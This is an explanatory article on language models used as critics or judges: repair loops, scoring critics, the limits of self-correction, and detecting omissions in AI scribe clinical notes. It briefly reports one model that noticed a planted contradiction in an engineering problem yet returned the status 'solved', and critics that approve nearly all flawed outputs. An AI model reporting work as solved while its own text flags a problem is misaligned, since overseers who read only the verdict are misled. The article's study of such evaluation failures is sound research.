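# Language models as critics: general and targeted questions, and loops of critique and repair

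## Critics, verdicts and repair loops

Companies and researchers now use large language models to check text as well as write it, because people cannot read all the summaries, computer programs and medical notes that models produce. A model that checks text is called a critic, or in many papers a "judge". It reads a candidate output, usually alongside the source material the output had to follow, and returns a verdict, a critique or both. A verdict is a decision, such as pass or fail, or a score out of ten, and a critique describes what is wrong.

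Some developers use a critic only to count failures. In other systems, a second step follows in which a model called the reviser uses the critique to rewrite the output, and the critic then reads the new version. This cycle, called a repair loop, repeats until a stopping rule ends it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a very simple version in which the same model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback. Each new revision prompt also contains the earlier drafts and feedback. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the actor's next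 attempt.

A wrong verdict does damage in both designs. If the critic passes a faulty draft, the loop stops and the fault remains. If it flags a draft that has no faults, the reviser changes it unnecessarily and may introduce a fault.

### A mistranslated voting rule

Suppose a club has the rule "Only members who have paid may vote", and the secretary asks a model to translate it into logic so that a program can apply it. If P means "has paid" and V means "may vote", the rule is V → P (anyone who may vote has paid). The model instead returns the converse, P → V (anyone who has paid may vote). Neither formula follows from the other.

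People make this mistake too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of how faithfully models translate into formal logic, lists it as "wrong direction". That category comes from a 2008 analysis of about 604,000 faulty translations by students. *Translation Tips*, a guide for logic students, calls "p only if q" the least intuitive of the English phrases that the arrow can translate.

An arrow formula is false in just one situation, where its left side is true and its right side is false. That leaves four kinds of member to check:

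| Member | The English rule | The model's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Has paid, may vote | allows | allows |
| Has paid, may not vote (suspended, say) | allows | rules out |
| Has not paid, may vote | rules out | allows |
| Has not paid, may not vote | allows | allows |

A critic asked the general question "Is this translation faithful?" can easily say yes, because the formula mentions the right people, condition and permission. The two members who come to mind first, one who paid and can vote and one who did not pay and cannot, are also consistent with both the rule and the formula.

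The targeted question is "Under this formula, could someone who has not paid vote?" To answer it, the critic has to work out the third row of the table. P is false there, so P → V holds whatever V is, and the answer is yes. The English rule clearly requires the answer to be no. The critic only has to evaluate this one case instead of judging faithfulness as a whole, which makes the conflict with the rule hard to miss. However, someone has to think of the case before the question can be asked.

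### Noticing a fault, describing it, fixing it

Getting from the wrong formula to the right one takes three abilities. The critic must detect that the translation fails and describe the failure, which is that the formula lets unpaid members vote. The reviser must then write V → P. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A critic might reject the formula for a bad reason, for instance that it leaves out the date of payment, and the reviser might then try to fix a fault that does not exist. Or the critique might be right but the revision too strong, such as "a member may vote if and only if that member has paid". This formula passes the targeted question because it lets no unpaid member vote, but it is still wrong about the suspended member who has paid.

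In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI on three separate tasks. Given a summary of a text, a model had to answer yes or no to whether the summary had flaws, write a critique of it, or improve it in response to a critique. The critiques lagged behind the yes-or-no answers, and the researchers found no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models grew. They inferred that even large models can have knowledge of a flaw that does not appear in their critiques.

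Current models also do the reverse, giving a sound critique but the wrong verdict. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on engineering problems containing a planted contradiction, without warning them. In one, a beam lies on a bed that can push it but not pull it. The calculation shows one end lifting off the bed, but a gauge reading in the problem implies that it stays down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the stated model of the bed, but still returned a solution with the status "solved". A program that reads only the status field misses the warning, and the same danger exists when a model is criticising someone else's work rather than solving a problem.

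Describing a fault includes locating it, which older models did poorly. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models struggled to pick out the mistake in a chain of reasoning, but did better at the reasoning task once they were told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still had difficulty locating errors in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution.

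*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared error detection with error correction on school arithmetic, again with older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected only 45 when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and corrected 43. Li concludes that the two abilities are largely independent. The detection figures are less informative than the correction figures because Li reports verdicts only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection.

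How much specific feedback helps the reviser seems to depend on the task. Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback ("avoid repeated calculations in the for loop"), generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and no feedback. ChatGPT sped up similar shares of programs in the three cases (27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8% respectively), but its scores for reversing the sentiment of a review were 43.2, 31.2 and zero.

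### Scoring a critic

A fair test of a critic needs faultless outputs as well as faulty ones. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faultless outputs that it flags. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Paired discrimination compares each faulty output with a corrected version that is identical except for the fault. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, define it as the share of pairs in which the critic scores the faulty version lower, plus half the share that tie. Chance performance is 0.5 on both measures.

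The counts below are invented. Four critics each read 100 outputs, ten of which are faulty, and then read corrected versions of those ten. The lenient critic scores each output out of ten and flags only those that score below five.

| | Approves everything | Flags everything | Careful | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged (of 10) | 0 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Faultless outputs flagged (of 90) | 0 | 90 | 18 | 0 |
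| Agreement with the truth | 90% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Pairs with faulty version lower / tied / higher | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Paired discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The critic that approves everything is right 90% of the time because 90% of the outputs are good, which makes it ten percentage points more accurate than the careful critic. But its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and would still be 0.5 if half the outputs were faulty.

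Paired discrimination can overstate a critic's ability. A lenient critic might give a faulty output seven and its twin eight, which orders the pair correctly but flags neither. Fox and colleagues treat the measure as an upper bound on what a critic could do, since a critic in ordinary use never has the twin.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a mathematical reason for preferring balanced accuracy when critics are used to compare models. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and x the true share of faulty outputs, the critic flags a share Dx + F(1 − x). The gap between two models' flagged shares is therefore (D − F) times the gap between their true shares. For example, if 10% of one model's outputs and 30% of another's are faulty, the careful critic, with D = 0.8 and F = 0.2, flags 26% and 38%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. A critic that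 approves everything has D − F = 0 and can't distinguish between models. Balanced accuracy equals (D − F + 1) / 2, so it ranks critics by how much of the gap they preserve.

In one real case, where 8.3% of the test items contained violations, plain accuracy was higher for a critic that caught 57% of them than for one that caught 76%. Balanced accuracy was higher for the second critic, 0.81 to 0.75. But a single number still hides whether a critic tends to miss faults or raise false alarms. Fox and colleagues always report the detection and false-alarm rates side by side, and call detection usable only if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance and false alarms stay at or below 10%. Reporting both rates seems better for a repair loop, because missed faults and needless rewrites may do very different amounts of harm.

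Some real critics come close to approving everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. Most of the critics accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid. Their overall agreement with the human labels still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A critic at exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid, so it scores better than that hypothetical critic on balanced accuracy (0.69) but worse on plain agreement (about 82%).

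*Self-Refine* reports a similar result on math problems. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of the solutions were wrong. Even if all the other feedback was on wrong solutions, ChatGPT would have flagged only about 24% of them.

### Feedback from the model and feedback from outside

Model-written critiques were first used to help human readers. Saunders and colleagues worried that people would miss flaws in outputs too long or too hard to check, and found that labellers who saw such critiques reported about 50% more flaws in summaries. When people had written the summaries to mislead, labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. In 2023, two papers removed the human reader from the loop. *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues) reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points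 over seven tasks, and *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues) reported 91% on a set of programming problems where GPT-4 had scored 80%. Other groups soon reported loops that left answers no better or made them worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this work and concluded that no study had reliably shown a model improving its answers on general tasks through self-feedback obtained by prompting alone.

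The survey mainly distinguishes feedback by its source. In self-feedback, the model that wrote the voting formula rereads it and comments without any new information. Outside feedback adds something the model did not have, such as a program's output, a search result, a person's correction or an answer key. A logic program could list the four kinds of member and show which of them the formula allows. It could not interpret the English rule, so the secretary would still have to supply the right answers for comparison. Feedback from a second language model is harder to classify because it comes from outside the first model but is still a model's judgement and may contain the same mistakes.

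The word "self" does not reliably show which arrangement a paper describes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses it even when separate critics or verifiers take part, as long as the process runs without continuing human supervision.

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found that revisers do well when the feedback is reliable, and that the bottleneck is producing reliable feedback. They trace some early successes to how the experiments were set up. In one *Reflexion* experiment, on questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key, which nobody has in ordinary use. *Self-Refine* gave the model weak or even wrong instructions for some first drafts and proper ones for the revisions, so part of the gain came from recovering from a bad start. Self-feedback can still work where checking is much easier than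 writing, as when the answer is a list whose items the model can verify one at a time, or a sentence that must contain certain words. Training a model specifically to give feedback also helped, but usually required a large number of examples.

Those conclusions rest on work up to May 2024, before OpenAI's o1 and later models whose training rewarded them for catching their own errors. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, repeat that self-correction suffers when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, but they cite the 2024 papers for this, so their survey adds little evidence about newer models. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, still describe self-correction as "elusive". They had models reason in separate, complete steps so that they could point to the faulty step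 and resume from there. This brought gains of 20–40% when an oracle, a source of verdicts that are always correct, had already established that the answer was wrong. Without the oracle, it still did better than other recent self-correction methods.

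## What theory says about general questions and repeated repair

### Coming up with a defect, then checking it

A critic asked "Is this correct?" must think of a way the output might be wrong, then check whether it is wrong in that way. Suppose a faulty output has one defect. If the critic thinks of that defect with probability n and then recognises it with probability c, its detection rate is n × c. For n = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this is only 9%. If the critic also flags 5% of faultless outputs, its balanced accuracy is (0.09 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

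A targeted question names the defect, so n is 1. Detection rises to 90% and balanced accuracy to about 0.93, although the critic is no better at checking than before.

In general, naming the defect adds c(1 − n) / 2 to balanced accuracy. It therefore adds little when the critic would have come up with the defect anyway or cannot check for it. A model that misreads "Only members who have paid may vote" as "All members who have paid may vote" will probably make the same mistake when asked about the unpaid voter.

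This calculation leaves out lucky hits, where the critic flags a faulty output for an irrelevant reason. If lucky hits are as common as false alarms, the critic flags 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 14%, of faulty outputs when asked the general question, and balanced accuracy is 0.54. The calculation also assumes that false alarms stay at 5% when the question changes. That could easily be wrong, since asking about a particular fault may make the critic more likely to report it.

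If a critic answered the general question ten times independently, and an output was flagged whenever any attempt found a fault, it would detect 61% of faulty outputs but also flag 40% of faultless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Real attempts are not independent. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on 350 pairs of answers in which one answer was objectively right. With a plain prompt, the model chose correctly 64.6% of the time. A prompt that told it to explain the topic to a beginner and look for gaps in the explanation raised this to 74.0%. On some pairs all ten attempts with this second prompt made the same mistake, and a majority vote over the ten reached 77.7%, whereas a vote over ten independent attempts at 74% would have reached about 94%.

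### The cost of a long checklist

If nobody knows which defect to ask about, a checklist can cover all the likely ones, but more questions mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a checklist has 25 targeted questions, and each raises a false alarm on 2% of faultless outputs. If the false alarms are independent, the probability that at least one question flags a faultless output is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

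With 90% detection, this checklist has a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, still much better than the general question. But a repair loop that uses it will rewrite two in five faultless outputs. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, each question could raise false alarms on only about 0.2% of faultless outputs. The total also depends on the assumption of independence. It stays at 2% if all the questions raise false alarms on the same outputs, and reaches 50% if no two of them ever do.

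A checklist also does nothing for a defect that is missing from it.

### Why a reviewer cannot certify that nothing is missing

Omissions are especially hard to identify, because there is nothing in the output to point at. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. In their setting, a reviewer receives a draft list and can check perfectly whether any candidate it names belongs on the true list. It does not have enough checks to cover every candidate outside the draft, and it has no other guarantee of completeness, such as the length of the true list. The reviewer can then expose any wrong entry with one check, but it cannot certify that the draft is complete.

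A club with five members shows why. The secretary's draft lists Ana and Ben as the members who may vote, and a reviewer can ask a registrar, who is always right, whether a member may vote, but only about two members. If Ben's name is a mistake, asking about Ben reveals it. Now suppose that Ana and Ben both belong on the list, and the reviewer asks about Cara and Dev. The registrar answers no both times. The reviewer still can't tell whether Eli may vote, so any verdict it gives on the draft would be wrong in one of the two cases. If it asks about Eli instead of Dev, it can't tell whether Dev may vote.

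A third question would settle the matter, because the reviewer could then ask about everyone outside the draft. A reviewer who knew that exactly three members may vote could also tell that someone is missing, though not who.

The argument applies to people and ordinary programs as well as language models. A reviewer can still notice an omission, for example by happening to ask about Eli. The argument's condition on the number of checks will not always hold. For example, a critic of a clinical note can search the transcript for facts that the note leaves out, if it can see the transcript.

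Chen and colleagues tested models in practice on 240 word senses from the dictionary database WordNet, each with a definition and an example sentence. They used WordNet's list of synonyms for each sense as the answer key. A model reviewed three versions of each list: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. It had to say which words to remove and which to add.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Needless removals per intact key | Needless additions per intact key |
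|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The smaller models added words, but rarely the missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also made between five and six needless additions for every intact key. Some of those additions were probably real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column may overstate the number of needless additions.

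To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the review with GPT-5.1 on lists defined by a mechanical rule. The reviewer saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught 94.3% of planted wrong words and restored 63.6% of missing ones. But it also removed at least one word from 64.0% of the intact lists and added at least one to 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the success rates leaves 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for omissions, and the confidence interval for omissions includes zero. On the WordNet keys, the corresponding figures were 0.20 and −0.27.

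This subtraction is rough because it compares how often the reviewer named a particular planted error with how often it made any edit to an intact list. It therefore understates the reviewer's ability on both kinds of error. The ordering of the two results seems more trustworthy than their sizes.

The formal argument also cannot explain the result with the mechanical rule. A reviewer who could see all 15 words could find every omission by checking each one, but the model did not find them all.

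If reviewers mainly catch wrong entries, repeated review should remove errors from a list without making it more complete. Chen and colleagues report a matching pattern in a deployed system that included a review stage in writing answer keys. Across 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one, although a model judged which keys were wrong.

### When checking is easier than producing

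Repair loops assume that a model can recognise a good output even when it cannot write one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons to expect this. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it, some computational problems have solutions that are quick to check but apparently slow to find, and models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it.

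The theory is clearest for computation. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a quick method that always finds one. Whether such a method exists is the question of whether P equals NP. Most complexity theorists believe that none exists, but this is unproved.

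A trained model can show the same gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained small models to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. The models did this accurately but could not produce a single correct route themselves. The paper proves that this can happen when a model scores an answer by how much training has raised the answer's probability. To rank answers accurately, such a model only needs training to have raised the probability of correct answers by a constant factor. If a correct route started with a probability of one in a trillion, doubling it can be enough to rank the route properly, but the model will still almost never write it.

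A route is easy to check partly because it is complete evidence in itself. Confirming that an output has no defects can be harder. In the club's voting rule, one row of the table, the unpaid voter, proves that the formula is wrong, but proving a formula right means ruling out a conflict in every row. That table has only four rows, but the number doubles with each added condition, and 30 conditions give more than a billion rows. Shortcuts often exist, though no known method is quick in every case. So there may be a short proof of a fault where there is no short proof of correctness, and a targeted question gives the critic a place to look for it.

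*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks whose answers follow from the input alone, tasks whose answers follow only once a missing piece of context is available, and tasks whose answers remain open whatever the context. The missing context is like the proposed route in that it makes an answer checkable. The paper warns that this analogy is loose, since an answer may follow from the input and still be very hard to compute.

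These facts are about problems, and they assume a checker that carries out the whole check. A language model that returns a verdict straight away may instead respond to whether the output looks like correct outputs it has seen, and it may miss the same errors as the writer. For some tasks, there is also no check easier than solving the problem. The natural way to verify the answer to a multiplication, for example, is to multiply again. *Variation in Verification* (2025) treats checking as an ability in its own right, and varies the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the writer and the strength of the critic separately.

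The experiments by Chen and colleagues show both the advantage of checking and its limits. Using the 15-word lists, they asked the same model either to write out every word that satisfies the rule or to judge each word in turn. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the model picks nearly all the right words and few wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.48 when writing the list and 0.77 when judging the words one by one.

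Much of this gap came from making the model answer in one pass. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 on writing lists with reasoning off and 0.98 with a low level of reasoning, almost the same as its score for judging. Smaller models also scored 0.98 to 1.00 when they could write the rule as a short program and have a computer run it. A reviewer with time to reason would therefore probably find more of the missing words too, at least where a clear rule decides what belongs.

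The advantage of checking can also vanish when a model checks its own suggestions. In another experiment, each of four models wrote ten lists, pooled them, and then judged every candidate in the pool. The pool never contained more than 55% of the correct words, and the final lists were worse than a single attempt for three of the models and about level for the fourth. The models had judged well when the researchers supplied the wrong candidates, but they did barely better than chance on their own wrong candidates, which tended to be near misses.

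Writing tests for computer programs is a counterexample to the 0.1 and 0.9 used above. A test suite is a set of inputs, each paired with the output a correct program should return. The Qwen models were fairly good at judging whether a given program was correct (F1 between 0.74 and 0.90), but the suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Seven in ten of Qwen2.5-14B's suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution because they specified the wrong behaviour.

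Chen and colleagues then replaced each wrong expected output with the one that the reference program returned. The share of suites that accepted the reference rose from 21% to 69%, and these suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had picked good cases but worked out their answers badly, so n was high and c was low, and a person who supplied more cases would have helped little. Reasoning helped less reliably here than it did for lists. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

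### Repair and breakage in a loop

Even a good critic can make a loop harmful if the reviser damages outputs that were already right. A simple model captures this. In each round, let r be the probability that a wrong output becomes right, and b the probability that a right output becomes wrong. If a share p of outputs is right before the round, the share afterwards is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r.

Accuracy stops changing when the loop breaks as many outputs as it repairs, that is, when pb = (1 − p)r. This gives a limit of r/(r + b). Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − r − b, so the starting accuracy affects the early rounds but not the limit.

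| Round | r = 0.2, b = 0.05 | r = 0.2, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 77.6% | 58.6% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 57.1% |

The critic's error rates affect both r and b. Suppose the reviser changes only flagged outputs, fixes half of the faulty ones whose fault the critic has found, and breaks half of the faultless ones. With the general question, r is half of 9% and b is half of 5%, so accuracy tends to 64%. With a targeted question that names the right defect, r is 45% and the limit is 95%. With the 25-question checklist, r is the same, but b rises to about 20% and the limit falls to 69%. Needless rewriting cancels most of the benefit of the checklist's better detection. A more careful reviser would change this result a lot, because false alarms do little harm if the reviser leaves sound outputs alone.

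A round raises accuracy only if r/b is greater than p/(1 − p). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with p. A writer that is right 75% of the time needs r to be more than three times b, and one that is right 95% of the time needs more than 19 times. At 95%, no repair rate can make up for a breakage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly, so a loop has many more correct answers to break than wrong ones to repair.

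Reitich illustrates this with an older published result. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school arithmetic problems correctly, but only 183 were right after a round of self-correction. Self-correction could have fixed at most the nine wrong answers, so it must have broken between eight and 17 correct ones. When the researchers told the model which answers were wrong and left the right ones alone, the total rose to 195.

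### How well the model fits

Several groups have arrived at this model independently, with different names for r and b. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call r the "critique score" and 1 − b the "confidence level", terms from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds for eight models and eight datasets, and the predicted curves were close to the real ones. They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level each time, as the formula requires. However, their loop only asked the question again, without a written critique, so the results are weak evidence on whether r and b stay steady when a critic describes faults.

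*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit and compares it with the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. The two differed by 2.88 percentage points on average. This is a weaker test if the rates come from the same rounds as the final accuracy, because repairs and breakages balance once accuracy has levelled off, so rates from those rounds must give the right limit whatever process produced them.

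Their results include one loop that improved accuracy and another that eventually reduced it. When an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama repeatedly reconsidered its answers to school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 71.1% to about 91%. When the stronger QwQ-32B did the same on competition problems, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.5% with up to eight rounds but fell to 75.0% with up to 32.

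The model assumes that r and b stay the same from round to round. There is good reason to doubt this, because some wrong outputs are easier to repair than others, and those tend to be repaired first. Suppose half of the wrong outputs have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The average r is 0.2 in the first round, 0.15 in the second and about 0.11 in the third. If no correct output ever breaks, a loop that starts at 70% accuracy can never pass 85%, because half of the original errors are never repaired. The simple formula predicts 100% accuracy from any starting point.

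Yang and colleagues derive their formula for a single question and assume that it holds for the average over a dataset. They found nearly constant averages for Llama3-8B, so the assumption can be good enough. Other studies suggest that errors are more persistent. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), models that chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question rarely switched to the right one later. When they wrote free answers, they sometimes fixed a mistake in one round and made a different one two rounds later.

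*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five rounds and found that rounds after the first revision added almost nothing new. That could mean r falls, but a loop with constant rates also levels off after one round if r + b is close to 1. The same paper shows why a repair rate needs a baseline. On questions with four options, a model that learns its answer is wrong and guesses among the other three will repair a third of its errors without understanding them.

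Earlier rounds can matter in other ways. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, whereas the loop in *Self-Refine* keeps all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. A reviser may also return a draft that the critic has already rejected.

r and b are not fixed properties of a model either. After Llama 3.2 had answered 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich showed it a Mistral model's worked solutions and had it solve the problems again. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones. In a separate test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs. It broke 28 of them (7.8%), and with extra material from Mistral in the prompt it broke 100 (28.0%). If a writer is right 95% of the time, breaking even 7.8% of its right answers would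 lose more than fixing all its wrong ones could gain.

Rates estimated on one set of problems can also predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich estimated r and b on two samples of arithmetic problems and predicted accuracy on a third. The average error was under one percentage point when the mix of difficulty was the same, but about seven points when the new set contained problems of a single difficulty. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty roughly halved that error. This suggests measuring repairs and breakages on the actual task before adding a loop, and again after changing the feedback.

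### Loops that stop when the critic approves

The limit r/(r + b) applies to a loop that keeps running, but most practical loops stop when the critic passes the output. With the general question from the start of this section, the critic would pass about nine in ten faulty drafts at the first reading, so no later round could repair them.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, analyse a stricter rule, under which an answer must pass five checks in a row. If a wrong answer passes one check with probability α, it passes all five with probability α⁵, assuming the checks are independent. They prove that if α⁵ is at least as large as the chance of repairing a rejected wrong answer, a loop that starts from a wrong answer ends with a right one no more than half the time. This is because in each round the loop is at least as likely to accept the wrong answer as to repair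 it. For α = 0.9, α⁵ is 0.59, so the reviser would need to fix well over half of the rejected wrong answers to beat those odds. If the five checks share mistakes, as Morandi's ten attempts did, a wrong answer is more likely to pass all five.

Liu and colleagues' alternative does not use the critic's verdict to decide when to stop. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 80 rounds, in 64 parallel runs, and took a majority vote over the answers from the last ten rounds. The vote can succeed even when most individual answers are wrong, because the wrong answers tend to differ from one another, which can leave the right answer as the most common. This method solved five of nine competition problems that the model could not solve by voting over single attempts, while the loop that depended on the critic's verdicts solved two. Some of that loop's failures were wrong answers that the critic had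 accepted, but Liu and colleagues found that its rule of giving up after ten rejections in a row did more harm, because it often ended the loop before the model had found a solution.

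## Changing the question: omissions in clinical notes

If a critic fails mainly because it never thinks of the defect, naming the defect should help a great deal. Notes by AI scribes allow a direct test. These programs listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the clinician to sign. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes. The critic here has a transcript of the consultation to search, unlike the reviewer in the proof about naming candidates.

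Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the scribe leaves it out. The general question is whether the note is accurate and complete, and the targeted one is whether it records the allergy. Sebastian Fox and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 pairs of notes. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output, and the researchers designed one of the methods that did well. They have released the pairs, the prompts and most of the critics' verdicts, so others can check much of the work.

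### Building notes with a known fault

The consultations came from two public collections of acted or simulated ones, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, and from scenarios the researchers wrote. Both collections include clinicians' notes, and the standard method is to score a machine's note against the clinician's. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of the clinicians' notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understood or treated the patient, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Many of the discrepancies were omitted facts, and in others the note turned a tentative remark ("i think you've got a little contusion") into a definite diagnosis.

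The 100% figure is partly due to a strict auditor, and the PriMock57 notes are short by design. But an answer key with this many gaps can't be used to test for omissions, because the test would miss anything that both the scribe and the clinician left out.

The researchers therefore built the key from the transcripts. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each, and three more model checks were used to find unsupported, trivial or missing items. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, along with lists of their facts, this procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. A model then corrected each clinician's note against the list, and the corrected note served as the faultless twin. These notes are only approximately faultless, since 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

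Each faulty note contains one planted error. Removing a fact was hard because 32% of the facts in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also deliberately built omissions that leave a trace. The examples in this table are invented.

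| Planted error | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 150 | The note never mentions the clindamycin allergy |
| Removal that leaves a fragment | 86 | The note says "allergy discussed" but does not name the drug |
| Removal that leaves a restatement | 57 | The allergy list omits clindamycin, but the plan says to avoid it because of the allergy |
| Addition | 95 | The note records an allergy that nobody mentioned |
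| Alteration | 107 | The note says that the patient has no drug allergies |

These add up to 495 because the researchers set aside five pairs from consultations they had used to develop prompts. They also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact was critical if losing it could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk. Two models agreed on these grades barely more often than chance until they had a written rubric.

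All the additions and alterations were built in an earlier round than most of the omissions, which is a weakness of the comparison. When the researchers used only the newly built omissions, the gap between omissions and the other errors grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329 in paired discrimination for the best critic. The difference in rounds therefore probably does not explain the main result.

### Eight versions of the general question

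The eight critic designs combine three choices, each with two options. The critic checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once, or asked it eight times and averaged the answers after moving the extreme ones closer to the rest. Every design used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, with reasoning turned off and a tight limit on answer length.

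| What the critic checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
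| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A note that leaves out an allergy can still be fully supported by the transcript, so a critic that checks only for support should score 0.5 on omissions. The four designs that also include a question about completeness are the fair test of detecting omissions, and they scored 0.54 to 0.63.

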